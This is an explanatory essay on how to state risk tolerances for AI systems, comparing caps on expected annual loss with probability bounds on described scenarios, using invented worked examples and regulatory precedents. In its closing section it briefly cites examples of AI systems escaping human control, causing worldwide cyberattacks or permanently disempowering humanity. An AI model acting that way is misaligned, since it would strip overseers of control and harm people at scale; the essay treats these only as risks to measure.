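# Setting a risk tolerance for AI systems: expected harm per year or probability bounds on scenarios

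## What a risk tolerance is and the two ways of writing one

A risk tolerance is a stated level of risk that an activity must not exceed. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have set such levels for decades, usually as a maximum probability of a catastrophic failure or a death, per flight-hour or per year. For artificial intelligence, a risk tolerance states the most harm people will accept from building or releasing a particular system, such as a language model that could help a criminal write malware. Many authors call it a "risk threshold".

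There are two main ways to write a risk tolerance. It can cap expected harm, which is probability times severity, in deaths or dollars per year. Or it can describe a harmful scenario and cap the probability that it happens within a given period.

### Risk as a set of triplets

In safety work, risk means the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take this definition from the international standards bodies and apply it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk more broadly, as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers only harm. A risk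 tolerance needs this narrower definition, and benefits matter when somebody decides how high to set the limit.

"Likelihood and severity" doesn't specify how the two combine. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) is more exact, and begins by separating risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, such as the ocean. Crossing the ocean is very risky in a rowboat but not in a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. Similarly, a model that knows a lot of virology is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use it and what obstacles they would face in causing harm.

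To ask about risk, they argue, is to ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each set of answers makes a triplet of scenario, probability and consequence, written (*s*, *p*, *x*), and the risk is the complete list of triplets. Here is such a list, with invented figures, for a coding model that a company is thinking of releasing:

| Scenario (*s*) | Probability per year (*p*) | Damage if it happens (*x*) |
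|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model to run a fraud campaign | 50% | $2 million |
| Criminals use it to shut down a hospital group's computers | 2% | $50 million |
| Attackers use it to cause a long regional blackout | 0.1% | $2 billion |

A real list would also have a row for scenarios nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick insist on including this row and think an analyst can assign it a probability like any other, starting from the evidence that no such scenario has happened yet. That evidence is weak when a technology has a short record.

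If the rows are sorted by damage, adding the probabilities from the bottom up gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. On these figures, there is a 0.1% chance per year of losing at least $2 billion, a 2.1% chance of losing at least $50 million, and a 52.1% chance of losing at least $2 million. (This assumes that the scenarios are mutually exclusive.) Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the whole curve rather than its average. They call the common phrase "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. The fraud and the hospital attack in the table both have an expected loss of $1 million a year, but few people would call them the same risk.

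"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" treats even a single risk curve as incomplete, because the probabilities are themselves uncertain. Its fuller definition is a family of curves, each with a degree of confidence attached. The paper uses "frequency" for counts over repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. Nobody has frequencies for AI harms that have never occurred, so the probabilities in a table of such scenarios record what somebody believes, and they change with what that person knows. The paper's example is a man in Los Angeles who reached into his mailbox, where someone had put a rattlesnake. If asked beforehand whether this was risky, he would have said of course not. A developer that has never tested its model for some dangerous ability is in much the same position, because it doesn't know whether the model has that ability.

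### Estimates, tolerances and the thresholds that stand in for them

A risk tolerance is a decision about how much risk is too much, whereas a risk estimate is a judgment of how much risk there is. The estimate can be wrong and should change as new test results come in, but a surprising test result is no reason to change the tolerance. If a company settles both at once, with a finished model waiting for release, it can easily end up setting the tolerance just above the estimate. Koessler and colleagues give protection against this kind of motivated reasoning as one of the main arguments for setting the tolerance beforehand. They admit that a company unable to adjust its tolerance has more reason to understate the risk.

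A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer requires extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, describes in words the abilities that would let a model give serious help to someone trying to cause severe harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records that a model that reaches one of these levels triggers a mitigation plan or a suspension of deployment until the company has dealt with the risk. Developers like these thresholds because testing what a model can do is far easier than estimating what will happen after its release. But ability is only a proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well prepared everyone else is. A model whose risk is well within a tolerance under strict access controls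 could far exceed it once anyone can download the model.

Labels don't reliably show whether a document contains a risk tolerance. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" for what were levels of capability. A risk tolerance specifies a likelihood and a severity, so a document with neither doesn't contain one.

A compute threshold, which is set on the amount of calculation used to train a model, is an even less direct measure of risk. The European Union's AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in a class with heavier duties. Training compute roughly predicts capability, which roughly predicts risk, so the errors compound. But developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training starts. Koessler and colleagues would use it as a first filter to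 select models for closer examination. Experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about how large a role compute should have, but widely agreed that it should not be the only basis for deciding whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first set its risk tolerance, then build a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how a particular ability could lead to harm. The company uses the model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the tolerance without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. Day to day, the company relies mostly on this threshold, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision.

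Developers have mostly skipped the first step. Ziosi and colleagues report that frontier developers still judge acceptability mainly by capability thresholds. Some frameworks link these thresholds to general scenarios of possible harm, but often leave out the surrounding conditions that make the harm more or less likely. I think the main practical reason to set an explicit tolerance is that without one, nobody can say how much risk a capability threshold allows, or whether the threshold for cyberattacks is anywhere near as strict as the one for biological weapons.

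### Tolerances that nobody has stated

Kaplan and Garrick write that safeguards can make a risk as small as anyone likes, but never zero. Any company that releases a model or starts a large training run therefore accepts some risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a release that carries a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions. The company accepts that risk even if it has never calculated the figure.

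So a developer without a stated tolerance still has one, implicit in what it releases and with which protections. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the whole industry and adds that most outsiders cannot tell what the implicit tolerance is. At best, they can infer upper and lower bounds. If a company puts the yearly chance of the blackout in the table at 0.1% and releases the model anyway, its tolerance for that blackout is at least 0.1%. If it later withholds another model on safety grounds, having estimated that chance at 1%, its tolerance is probably below 1%. If the company has made no estimates, neither its board nor the public can infer even these bounds. Campos and colleagues worry most that, without a fixed limit, risk can keep rising as models become more capable and safeguards become less adequate.

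Kaplan and Garrick would have had doubts about the remedy. They argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people take risks for the sake of benefits. A risk worth taking today stops being acceptable when someone finds a cheap way to reduce it or a safer way to get the same benefit. Declining to build something also carries risks, which need the same analysis. On this view, whether a risk is acceptable depends on how the option that carries it compares with the alternatives, and a number set on its own leaves out that comparison.

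This is a good argument for considering benefits and alternatives when picking the number, and for revisiting it later. It is a weaker argument against writing the number down because, as Koessler and colleagues observe, companies already make these trade-offs implicitly whenever they decide to develop or deploy a system.

### From the Seoul commitments to the two forms

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it chose them. If no mitigation can keep a risk below the threshold, the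 company undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The commitments are voluntary, and a closing note allows companies to define the threshold by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors. A signatory could therefore meet the commitments without stating a probability. Under the same note, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' published policies, found the policies' commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether a company had kept them.

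In a paper published a month after the Seoul summit, Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. They offered a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They noted that severity can also be defined by an event, such as a successful cyberattack or the acquisition of a biological weapon, rather than a quantity.

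In February 2025 Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, turned these possibilities into two named forms. They prefer the product of probability and severity per unit of time, and present it as the long-term goal because other industries with consequences for society work that way. For risks whose severity is hard to quantify, they allow a numerical bound on the probability of a scenario described in words, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure.

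### What each form keeps of the triplet

Suppose the company with the coding model sets its tolerance in the product form, at no more than $5 million of expected damage per year. Multiplying probability by damage in each row of the table gives $1 million for the fraud, $1 million for the hospital attack and $2 million for the blackout. The total is $4 million, so the model is within the tolerance. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, treats this sum, the expected value, as one of several measures that an analyst can compute from Kaplan and Garrick's list. The sum doesn't indicate which scenarios contribute to it or how widely the outcomes vary. For example, a model whose only danger was a 0.2% yearly chance of the same $2 billion blackout would also have an expected damage of $4 million per year.

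Suppose the company instead writes a scenario bound of no more than a 0.05% chance per year that the model enables a long regional blackout. The estimate is 0.1%, so the same model fails. This bound specifies a scenario and its probability, but it indicates the size of the damage only through the words "long" and "regional", and it doesn't cover the other rows. The fraud and the hospital attack could both become twice as likely without exceeding the limit, so a company that relied on this form would need a bound for each scenario it cared about.

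A risk tolerance can also cap one point on the risk curve, for example by allowing at most a 1% chance per year of damage of $50 million or more. Such an exceedance bound specifies severity as a number but does not distinguish between individual scenarios. The coding model also exceeds this limit, with a 2.1% chance per year.

Campos and colleagues thus prefer the reduction that Kaplan and Garrick warned against, and risk analysts have not settled the matter. Aven (2010) lists both expected loss and the set of triplets among the definitions in use. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they serve different purposes. Kaplan and Garrick were describing risk, and a full description should leave nothing out, whereas a tolerance has to give a yes or a no. Kaplan and Garrick concede that two risk curves often cannot be ranked until each is reduced to a single number, with "a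 great loss of information". Either form of tolerance loses some information. In the invented case, a company that cared only about total damage would lose nothing important by using the product of probability and harm, but one that would refuse a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a regional blackout, whatever the total damage, would have approved a model it meant to stop.

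## Writing a tolerance as probability times severity per year

A tolerance in the product form caps expected annual loss, the kind of sum that came to $4 million for the coding model. In general terms:

expected annual loss = *f*₁ × *x*₁ + *f*₂ × *x*₂ + …

Here *f* is how many times a year a harmful event happens on average, and *x* is the damage each time.

The formula uses frequency because some events happen more than once a year. If criminals ran four fraud campaigns a year with the coding model, at $2 million each, the fraud would add $8 million to the total, even though the probability of fraud in a year can't go above 100%. For rare events, frequency and probability are almost equal, so the analyst can use either. Unlike in the risk curve, the scenarios don't have to be mutually exclusive, because average losses can be added even when events are linked. But the analyst must count each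 dollar of damage only once. If the blackout also shut down the hospital group's computers, the hospital's losses would belong in one row of the table, not both.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the calculation for cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. If 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected annual loss is $10 million. An AI model that raised the success rate to 1.5% would add $5 million a year.

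Some regulators already limit an expected value. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches, and its *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) allows at most 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties among the public per launch, an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. A launch just meets this limit if it has a one-in-10,000 chance of hurting one person, or a one-in-a-million chance of hurting a hundred people.

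### Different risks with the same expected loss

One AI system might have accidents that kill one person every year, while another might have a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people. Both have an expected loss of one death per year, so a cap on expected deaths either permits both or rules out both.

Over a century, the system with frequent accidents kills 100 people, and investigators can learn from each death. The system with the rare disaster has a 99.99% chance of killing nobody in that time. Its record would probably be just as clean if the true yearly chance were one in 10,000, which would make its expected loss 100 deaths a year. An error in the estimate therefore shows up quickly for the frequent accidents, but may not show up for the rare disaster until it happens.

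### Exceedance bounds and F-N curves

An exceedance bound directly limits the probability of large losses. For example, it might cap the chance of $500 million or more in damage at 1% per year.

Regulators concerned with deaths often set many such limits at once by drawing a line on an F-N diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows *F*, the yearly frequency of events that kill *N* or more people. Both axes go up in factors of ten, so small accidents and catastrophes fit on one page. Koessler and colleagues found that, at least for deaths, regulators seem to use several pairs of likelihood and severity much more often than a single pair.

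Suppose an AI system for dispatching ambulances causes, on average, an accident with one death every ten years, an accident with ten deaths every thousand years, and an accident with 1,000 deaths every million years. Its F-N curve starts at about 0.1 accidents a year with one or more deaths, then falls to about 0.001 for ten or more and 0.000001 for 1,000 or more. The system passes if this curve stays below the limit line everywhere. The expected annual loss is 0.111 deaths, which is also the sum of the curve's heights at *N* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The curve therefore determines the expected loss, but many different curves have the same expected loss.

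An F-N curve counts the deaths in each event separately, whereas a limit on a year's damage applies to the total. Twelve frauds of $50 million each add up to $600 million, which exceeds an annual limit of $500 million even though each fraud is far below it. A tolerance should state whether it applies to each event or to the year's total.

### What a cap on expected loss guarantees

A cap on expected loss also limits the chance of very large losses. By Markov's inequality, the chance of losing *a* or more in a year is at most the expected annual loss divided by *a*. Suppose a company keeps its expected loss at or below $5 million a year, and let *q* be the chance of losing $500 million or more in a year. Those bad years contribute at least *q* × $500 million to the average, and the other years can't reduce the average below that amount, because losses are never negative. So *q* × $500 million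 is at most $5 million, and *q* is at most 1%.

Markov's inequality gives a ceiling, and the true chance is often well below it. The coding model's expected loss of $4 million allows up to an 8% chance of losing at least $50 million, but the actual chance is 2.1%. An exceedance bound therefore adds to a cap on expected loss only if it is stricter than Markov's ceiling. If a company has already capped its expected loss at $5 million, also limiting the chance of losing at least $500 million to 1% adds nothing.

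Another reason to keep benefits out of the sum is that the guarantee no longer holds if the company subtracts them from losses. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per year of causing a $500 million disaster, and in any year without a disaster it saves its users $5.2 million by detecting fraud. Its net expected loss is about $4.9 million, which is within the cap, but the chance of disaster is twice Markov's ceiling.

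An exceedance bound does not limit expected loss. A model with a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 billion in damage meets a limit of 1% on damage of $500 million or more, but its expected loss is $5 billion a year, a thousand times the $5 million cap. A model that caused $499 million of damage every year would also meet the limit. The company can add further bounds, such as 0.1% for $5 billion and 0.01% for $50 billion, but losses beyond the last bound could still be any size. This matters most when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total.

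Campos and colleagues prefer the product form, but their fictional example is an exceedance bound. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks for testing models, the developer must protect it to a specified level of security to keep the risk of "damages below $500M below 1% per year". Taken literally, this limits the chance of small damage, so the intended limit is presumably on damage above $500 million. Multiplying the two numbers gives $5 million, but the rule doesn't cap the expected annual loss at that amount, because it would allow a model with slightly less than a 1% annual chance of a $500 billion disaster.

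Murray and colleagues, who work at SaferAI like most of that paper's authors, give examples of both kinds of figure. One is the probability that a year's cyber damage exceeds a given sum. Another is 90% confidence that the *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion, where the 90% describes how sure the analysts are about an average and isn't the chance of a bad year. A company can avoid confusion by writing the limit out as a full sentence:

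- *Expected annual loss:* "The average damage that the model causes, over everything that might happen, must not exceed $5 million per year."
- *Exceedance bound:* "The probability that the model causes total damage of $500 million or more in a year must not exceed 1%."

### Aversion to large accidents

A regulator that wants to treat every death alike should draw the limit line on an F-N diagram so that accidents with ten times as many deaths are allowed one tenth as often. Many regulators are stricter about large accidents and draw a steeper line.

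The Netherlands does so for nuclear plants. An accident that kills ten or more people may have a frequency of at most 10⁻⁵ per year, and for *n* times as many deaths the permitted frequency is *n*² times lower. The rule is in the Nuclear Facilities, Fissionable Materials and Ores Decree, which also covers the licensing of these plants, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *National Report of the Netherlands for the 10th Review Meeting in 2026*. The formula gives these limits:

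| Deaths in one accident | *n* | Permitted frequency per year | Deaths × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 billion | 800 million | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |

The rule allows a hundred times fewer expected deaths from accidents that kill 1,000 people than from accidents that kill ten. If it weighted every death equally, the last column would have the same figure in every row.

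One argument for the steeper line is that a disaster does harm beyond the deaths themselves, because it can overwhelm hospitals and governments that would cope with the same number of deaths spread over many years. An argument against it is that each victim of a small accident loses as much as each victim of a large one. A regulator who spends heavily on preventing large accidents may also save fewer people than the same money could save elsewhere.

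A company that wants to express this aversion as a single number can cap the expected *square* of the deaths in a year. If the expected square is at most 0.001, Markov's inequality implies that the chance of *N* or more deaths is at most 0.001/*N*², which is the Dutch line.

The bottom row of the table applies the formula to the death of everyone alive, which some people fear from advanced AI. A frequency of 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year means once in about 6 × 10²² years, more than four trillion times the age of the universe. No evidence could show that any activity meets this limit. Even the limit for 1,000 deaths, 10⁻⁹ per year, is far too low to confirm by direct observation, which would take about three billion accident-free years to give 95% confidence. Engineers can argue for such a figure by combining the measured failure rates of valves, pumps and other parts. Nobody has comparable measurements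 for the steps that lead to an AI catastrophe, and even with them, the chance of a mistake in the analysis would be vastly greater than 10⁻²³. Anyone who uses the Dutch formula for AI should therefore apply it only up to some number of deaths and set a separate limit for anything worse, high enough that evidence can help show whether it is met.

### The unit of time

Koessler and colleagues note that aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year. The rocket limit is per launch. A limit per unit of activity holds small and large operators to the same standard, but it doesn't limit the total harm, which grows with the activity. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, another chapter of the engineering textbook, gives the example of a car whose technical failures cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year while few people own one. Once the manufacturer has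 sold 10 million, the average is 100 deaths a year, although the risk to each individual is unchanged.

A limit per query or per release of an AI model lets the total risk per year grow with the number of queries or releases. A developer that accepts a 0.1% chance of disaster per release, and releases ten models a year, accepts about a 1% chance per year. A limit per calendar year on everything the developer has in use would prevent this.

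Converting between units can introduce hidden assumptions. American rules allow fewer than one catastrophic aircraft failure per billion flight-hours, which both Campos et al. and Murray et al. translate into one per 114,155 aircraft-years. They divide a billion by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, so the figure applies to an aircraft that flies continuously. An aircraft that flew 3,000 hours a year would take about 333,000 years to fly a billion hours.

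The usual formula for converting a yearly probability *p* to a period of *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ. Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one year passes without the event, and raising it to the power *T* gives the chance that all *T* years do. A probability of 1% a year becomes 9.6% over ten years and 63% over a century. Campos and colleagues suggest, as an example, a limit of 10% a year for damage to critical infrastructure, which becomes 65% over ten years. Expected losses are simply multiplied by the number of years, so $5 million a year becomes $50 million over ten years.

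The formula assumes that the probability stays constant and that the years are independent, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI. If models become more capable and the probability doubles each year from 1%, the chance of at least one disaster in five years is 28%, compared with 4.9% at a constant 1%. The formula can also overestimate the risk. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model has a hidden flaw, and that the flaw, if it exists, has a 50% chance of causing a disaster in any given year. The probability of a disaster is 1% in the first year but just under 2% over ten years, because a model without the flaw never causes one. Most of the risk then comes early, and a first year without a disaster is good evidence that the model is safe.

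Koessler and colleagues suggest that a twelve-month period may suit AI because it matches the yearly business cycle. But they note that someone who uses a model to develop a biological weapon may need several years, so the attack would fall outside the period. A longer period would include more of these harms but would be harder to assess. Alternatively, the limit can cover all the damage that follows from one year's use of the model, whenever it appears. An attack in 2030 that relied on a model's help in 2027 would then count towards the limit for 2027, and the developer would have to estimate it in advance.

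Some harms are still hard to express as probability times severity per year. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up through many steps over time, such as disruption of the labour market. A limit in deaths or dollars per year could leave these harms out altogether, and if it does, whoever sets the limit should say so.

### Which harms and systems the limit covers

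Every limit also needs a scope. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit covering fewer scenarios should be lower, because those scenarios are a smaller share of the total risk. Before 2016, the FAA had separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast waves, each of 30 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties per launch, which together allowed 90 × 10⁻⁶. The new combined limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ is about the same in total, but operators can divide it among the hazards as they like. A launch with an expected 60 × 10⁻⁶ casualties from debris and 10 × 10⁻⁶ from each of the other two hazards would have failed the old test but passes the new one.

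The agency also decided to write the limit with one significant figure because the estimates are so uncertain. A launch with an estimate of up to 149 × 10⁻⁶ no longer needs a waiver, since that rounds down to 1 × 10⁻⁴. ACTA, one of the companies that commented on the proposal, objected to the rounding. The new limit and the rounding together raised the highest acceptable estimate by about two thirds over the sum of the old limits for the three hazards. A tolerance for AI, where estimates are even less certain, needs a rounding rule that the company sets in advance. It also needs a rule on exemptions. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* concerns SpaceX's request to waive the limit for some flights of its Starship rocket.

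Dividing a limit can leave gaps. The 2016 rule gave launch and reentry separate limits, and ACTA pointed out that neither covered a spacecraft that broke down in orbit and later fell to Earth out of control. The FAA agreed, and replied that the law lets it license only intentional reentries. An AI developer that set one limit for training and another for public release could make a similar mistake by overlooking stolen copies of a model it never released.

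The limit also has to specify which people it covers and which ways of harming them count. American nuclear regulators consider the population within 50 miles of a plant. Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may have to cover the whole world, because companies offer their models globally and a cyberattack can reach any connected system. They suggest that a limit could include harm to users and harm caused by criminals who use the model, but exclude indirect effects such as job losses.

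The number of systems matters just as much. If ten developers each run a system with a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6% a year, the same as for one system over ten years. To keep the whole industry at 1%, each developer would have to stay at about 0.1%. Adding the risks this way may overstate the danger from misuse, since a criminal who can choose among ten models doesn't commit ten times as many crimes. It is more reasonable for accidents and loss of control, where each system can fail by itself.

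Campos and colleagues describe a risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, and treat it as a budget that a developer divides among capabilities. A company that wanted to improve its model's coding ability could allot a larger share to cyberattacks. They propose that experts advise on the split, taking into account the benefits of each capability. Expected loss suits this approach because losses from different scenarios can be added together. The coding model uses $4 million of its $5 million cap, which leaves $1 million for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Dividing a budget between companies is harder. If each company sets its own tolerance, nobody is responsible for the total, and each new competitor adds to it. A regulator could set a total for the industry and divide it, but would have to decide whether a company with more users deserves a larger share.

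### Marginal risk and the baseline

Criminals attacked computers long before language models existed, and a developer can't take responsibility for all of their crimes. For risks that predate AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting marginal risk, the amount the AI system adds to a baseline. The limit should be in absolute terms, such as deaths or percentage points, because the same percentage increase means far more deaths from a common cause, like heart attacks, than from a rare one, like shark attacks. When AI creates a new risk, such as a system escaping human control, the baseline is zero, so the marginal risk is the whole risk.

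Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines for marginal risk. Some compare a new model with what humans can do unaided, and others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. The choice can decide whether a model passes. Suppose that two companies release equally capable models, and that either one is enough to help a criminal shut down a hospital. Because the criminal could have used either model, each company would report a marginal risk of zero when using the other's model as its baseline, even though the attack would not have happened if neither model had been released.

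A baseline that moves with each release also allows the total risk to grow gradually. Suppose the chance of a long regional blackout was 0.1% a year before language models, and each new model may add at most 0.02 percentage points to the risk from the models already available. After twenty releases, all within the limit, the chance could be 0.5% a year. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. They mention a European transport rule, known by its French abbreviation, GAMAB, which also compares a new system with existing ones but allows no additional risk. That rule makes more sense for a train that replaces an older train than for an AI model that people use alongside the previous ones.

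Competition makes the choice of baseline harder still. If a company's baseline includes the models it expects rivals to release soon, almost anything it does will seem to add little risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to do so.

Murray and colleagues use attackers who make little or no use of AI as their baseline. This baseline doesn't move when a competitor releases a model, so it prevents the creep. But as more attackers use AI, attacks without it become harder to observe, and the baseline becomes a guess. A company could reduce this problem by recording its estimate once, with a date, and changing it only for reasons unrelated to AI, such as growth in the number of computers. A cap on the total risk would still be worthwhile, because a power outage does the same harm whichever model made the last small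 contribution to the risk.

To settle all these questions, the coding model's limit would have to change from "no more than $5 million a year" to something like: "One calendar year's use of all the company's models must not add more than $5 million to the damage expected worldwide, at any later date, compared with the company's 2022 estimate for a world without language models."

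## Measuring how bad a harm would be

The coding model's limit is in dollars, but one of its three scenarios is an attack on a hospital group. If patients die in the attack, the company has to either leave their deaths out of the sum or put a dollar value on them.

### Deaths, injuries and money

Koessler and colleagues list fatalities, injuries and economic damage as possible measures of severity. Murray and colleagues choose a unit based on the type of risk, and measure the harm from cyberattacks in US dollars. For a biological weapon, the number of deaths would be a better measure. But a company that uses a different unit for each risk can't add the risks together, or tell whether it is stricter about one than another.

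The usual way to convert deaths into dollars is the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation uses this value, in 2024 prices, based on studies that compare wages in dangerous jobs with wages in safer ones. For injuries, the department uses a fraction of it, such as 10.5% for a serious injury and 59.3% for a critical one.

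Suppose the hospital attack would kill five patients as well as causing $50 million of damage. At $13.7 million per death, the total harm is $118.5 million, and a 2% yearly chance of it adds $2.37 million to the expected loss. With $1 million for the fraud and $2 million for the blackout, the model's expected loss is $5.37 million a year, over the $5 million cap. At $10 million per death, it would be exactly $5 million, and the model would pass. A company that sets its tolerance in money should therefore fix the value of a life at the same time, before it has an estimate to compare with the tolerance.

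Using this value for harm from AI raises several objections. Willingness to pay rises with income, so a company that scaled the value to local incomes would count ten deaths in a country with a tenth of American incomes as one American death. Using a single value worldwide avoids this. The wage studies also concern risks that workers knew about and were paid extra to take, whereas the patients in the hospital did not agree to the risk and receive no compensation for it. Finally, the figure applies only to small risks. Somebody who would accept $137 to face a 1-in-100,000 chance of death would not accept $13.7 million to face certain death, so the figure is too low for anyone whose risk is large, such as a patient on a ventilator when the computers fail.

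The value of a statistical life also gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at five. Health economists often count years of healthy life lost instead, which gives the child's death more weight. Critics object that this undervalues old or disabled people.

A company can avoid converting between deaths and money by setting a separate limit for each. But then a model slightly over one limit and far below the other fails, while a model just inside both passes, even if most people would consider the first safer.

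### Heavy-tailed losses

The choice of unit doesn't settle how large the losses could be. Researchers often describe heavy-tailed losses with a Pareto distribution, which has a minimum loss *x* and an exponent α. The chance that a loss reaches *y* or more is (*x*/*y*)ᵅ, so a smaller exponent makes huge losses more common. The average loss is α*x*/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite if it is 1 or below:

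| Exponent | Average loss | Chance that a loss is at least 1,000 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3*x* | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.1 | 11*x* | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.7 | infinite | 1 in 126 |

The average loss can be infinite even if every individual loss is finite. In that case, the average of the recorded losses never settles on a value, because every so often a new loss is large enough to pull it up.

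If losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, half of the expected loss comes from the roughly 1 in 2,000 events that are at least 1,000 times the minimum loss. A record of 100 events has about a 95% chance of including none of these, so an analyst relying on it would probably estimate the average far too low.

Fitting the exponent to the data and calculating the average from it is better, but requires a lot of data. The standard error of the usual estimate is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of losses. With 30 losses and a true exponent of 1.1, that is 0.2, so the 95% range runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. The average loss is infinite at the bottom of that range and three times the minimum loss at the top. Even with 1,900 recorded losses, which no AI developer has, the exponent would only narrow to between 1.05 and 1.15, and the average could still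 be anywhere from 8 to 21 times the minimum.

Some published estimates of the tail exponent for related harms are below 1. Cirillo and Taleb (*Tail risk of contagious diseases*, 2020) studied 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed at least 1,000 people, and found an exponent low enough to imply an infinite average. The true average is finite because deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, but it still depends heavily on the exponent. If the minimum is 1,000 deaths and the maximum is 8 billion, the average epidemic kills about 3,000 people at an exponent of 1.5, 390,000 at 0.7 and 1.4 million at 0.6.

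Researchers disagree about the shape of the distribution for cyberattacks. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) estimated an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in a data breach. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that a log-normal distribution fitted breach sizes well. A log-normal distribution is also heavy-tailed, but its average is always finite.

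Both papers count records rather than dollars, and this choice can determine whether the average is finite. If the cost of a breach grew only with the square root of the number of records, an exponent of 0.7 for records would become 1.4 for dollars, and the average cost would be finite.

When a harm is this heavy-tailed, a single figure for expected loss depends mostly on the exponent the analyst chooses. The analyst should show the result for several plausible exponents, and the company should also limit the probability of losses above a size for which there is some evidence.

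### Harms without an agreed unit

Loss of control over an AI system means the system acts in ways that nobody can correct or stop. How bad that would be depends on what the system does next. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) gives examples of harm at six levels of severity, and uncontrolled AI systems appear at several of them. In one example, from a level that starts at 40,000 deaths, an AI system advances faster than people can follow and causes devastating cyberattacks worldwide before somebody shuts it down. In another, from a level that starts at 500 million deaths, an AI system permanently strips humanity of power.

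One solution is to treat loss of control as a step on the way to harm and to measure only the deaths and damage that follow. Wisakanto and colleagues treat infrastructure this way, classing the failure of a power grid as a hazard and the disruption from a long outage as the harm. But people who could no longer decide anything about their own future would then count as unharmed as long as they were healthy and well fed.

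The harm from manipulating public opinion is difficult to measure. An analyst could count the people whose views an AI-written campaign changed, or the votes it moved, but a 2% shift can decide a close national election and make no difference in a safe constituency. The analyst also has to judge which of the persuasion was deceptive, because changing someone's mind with true and relevant arguments does no harm. Roughly half the voters will be pleased with the result, so the harm is to the fairness of the process, which has no natural unit.

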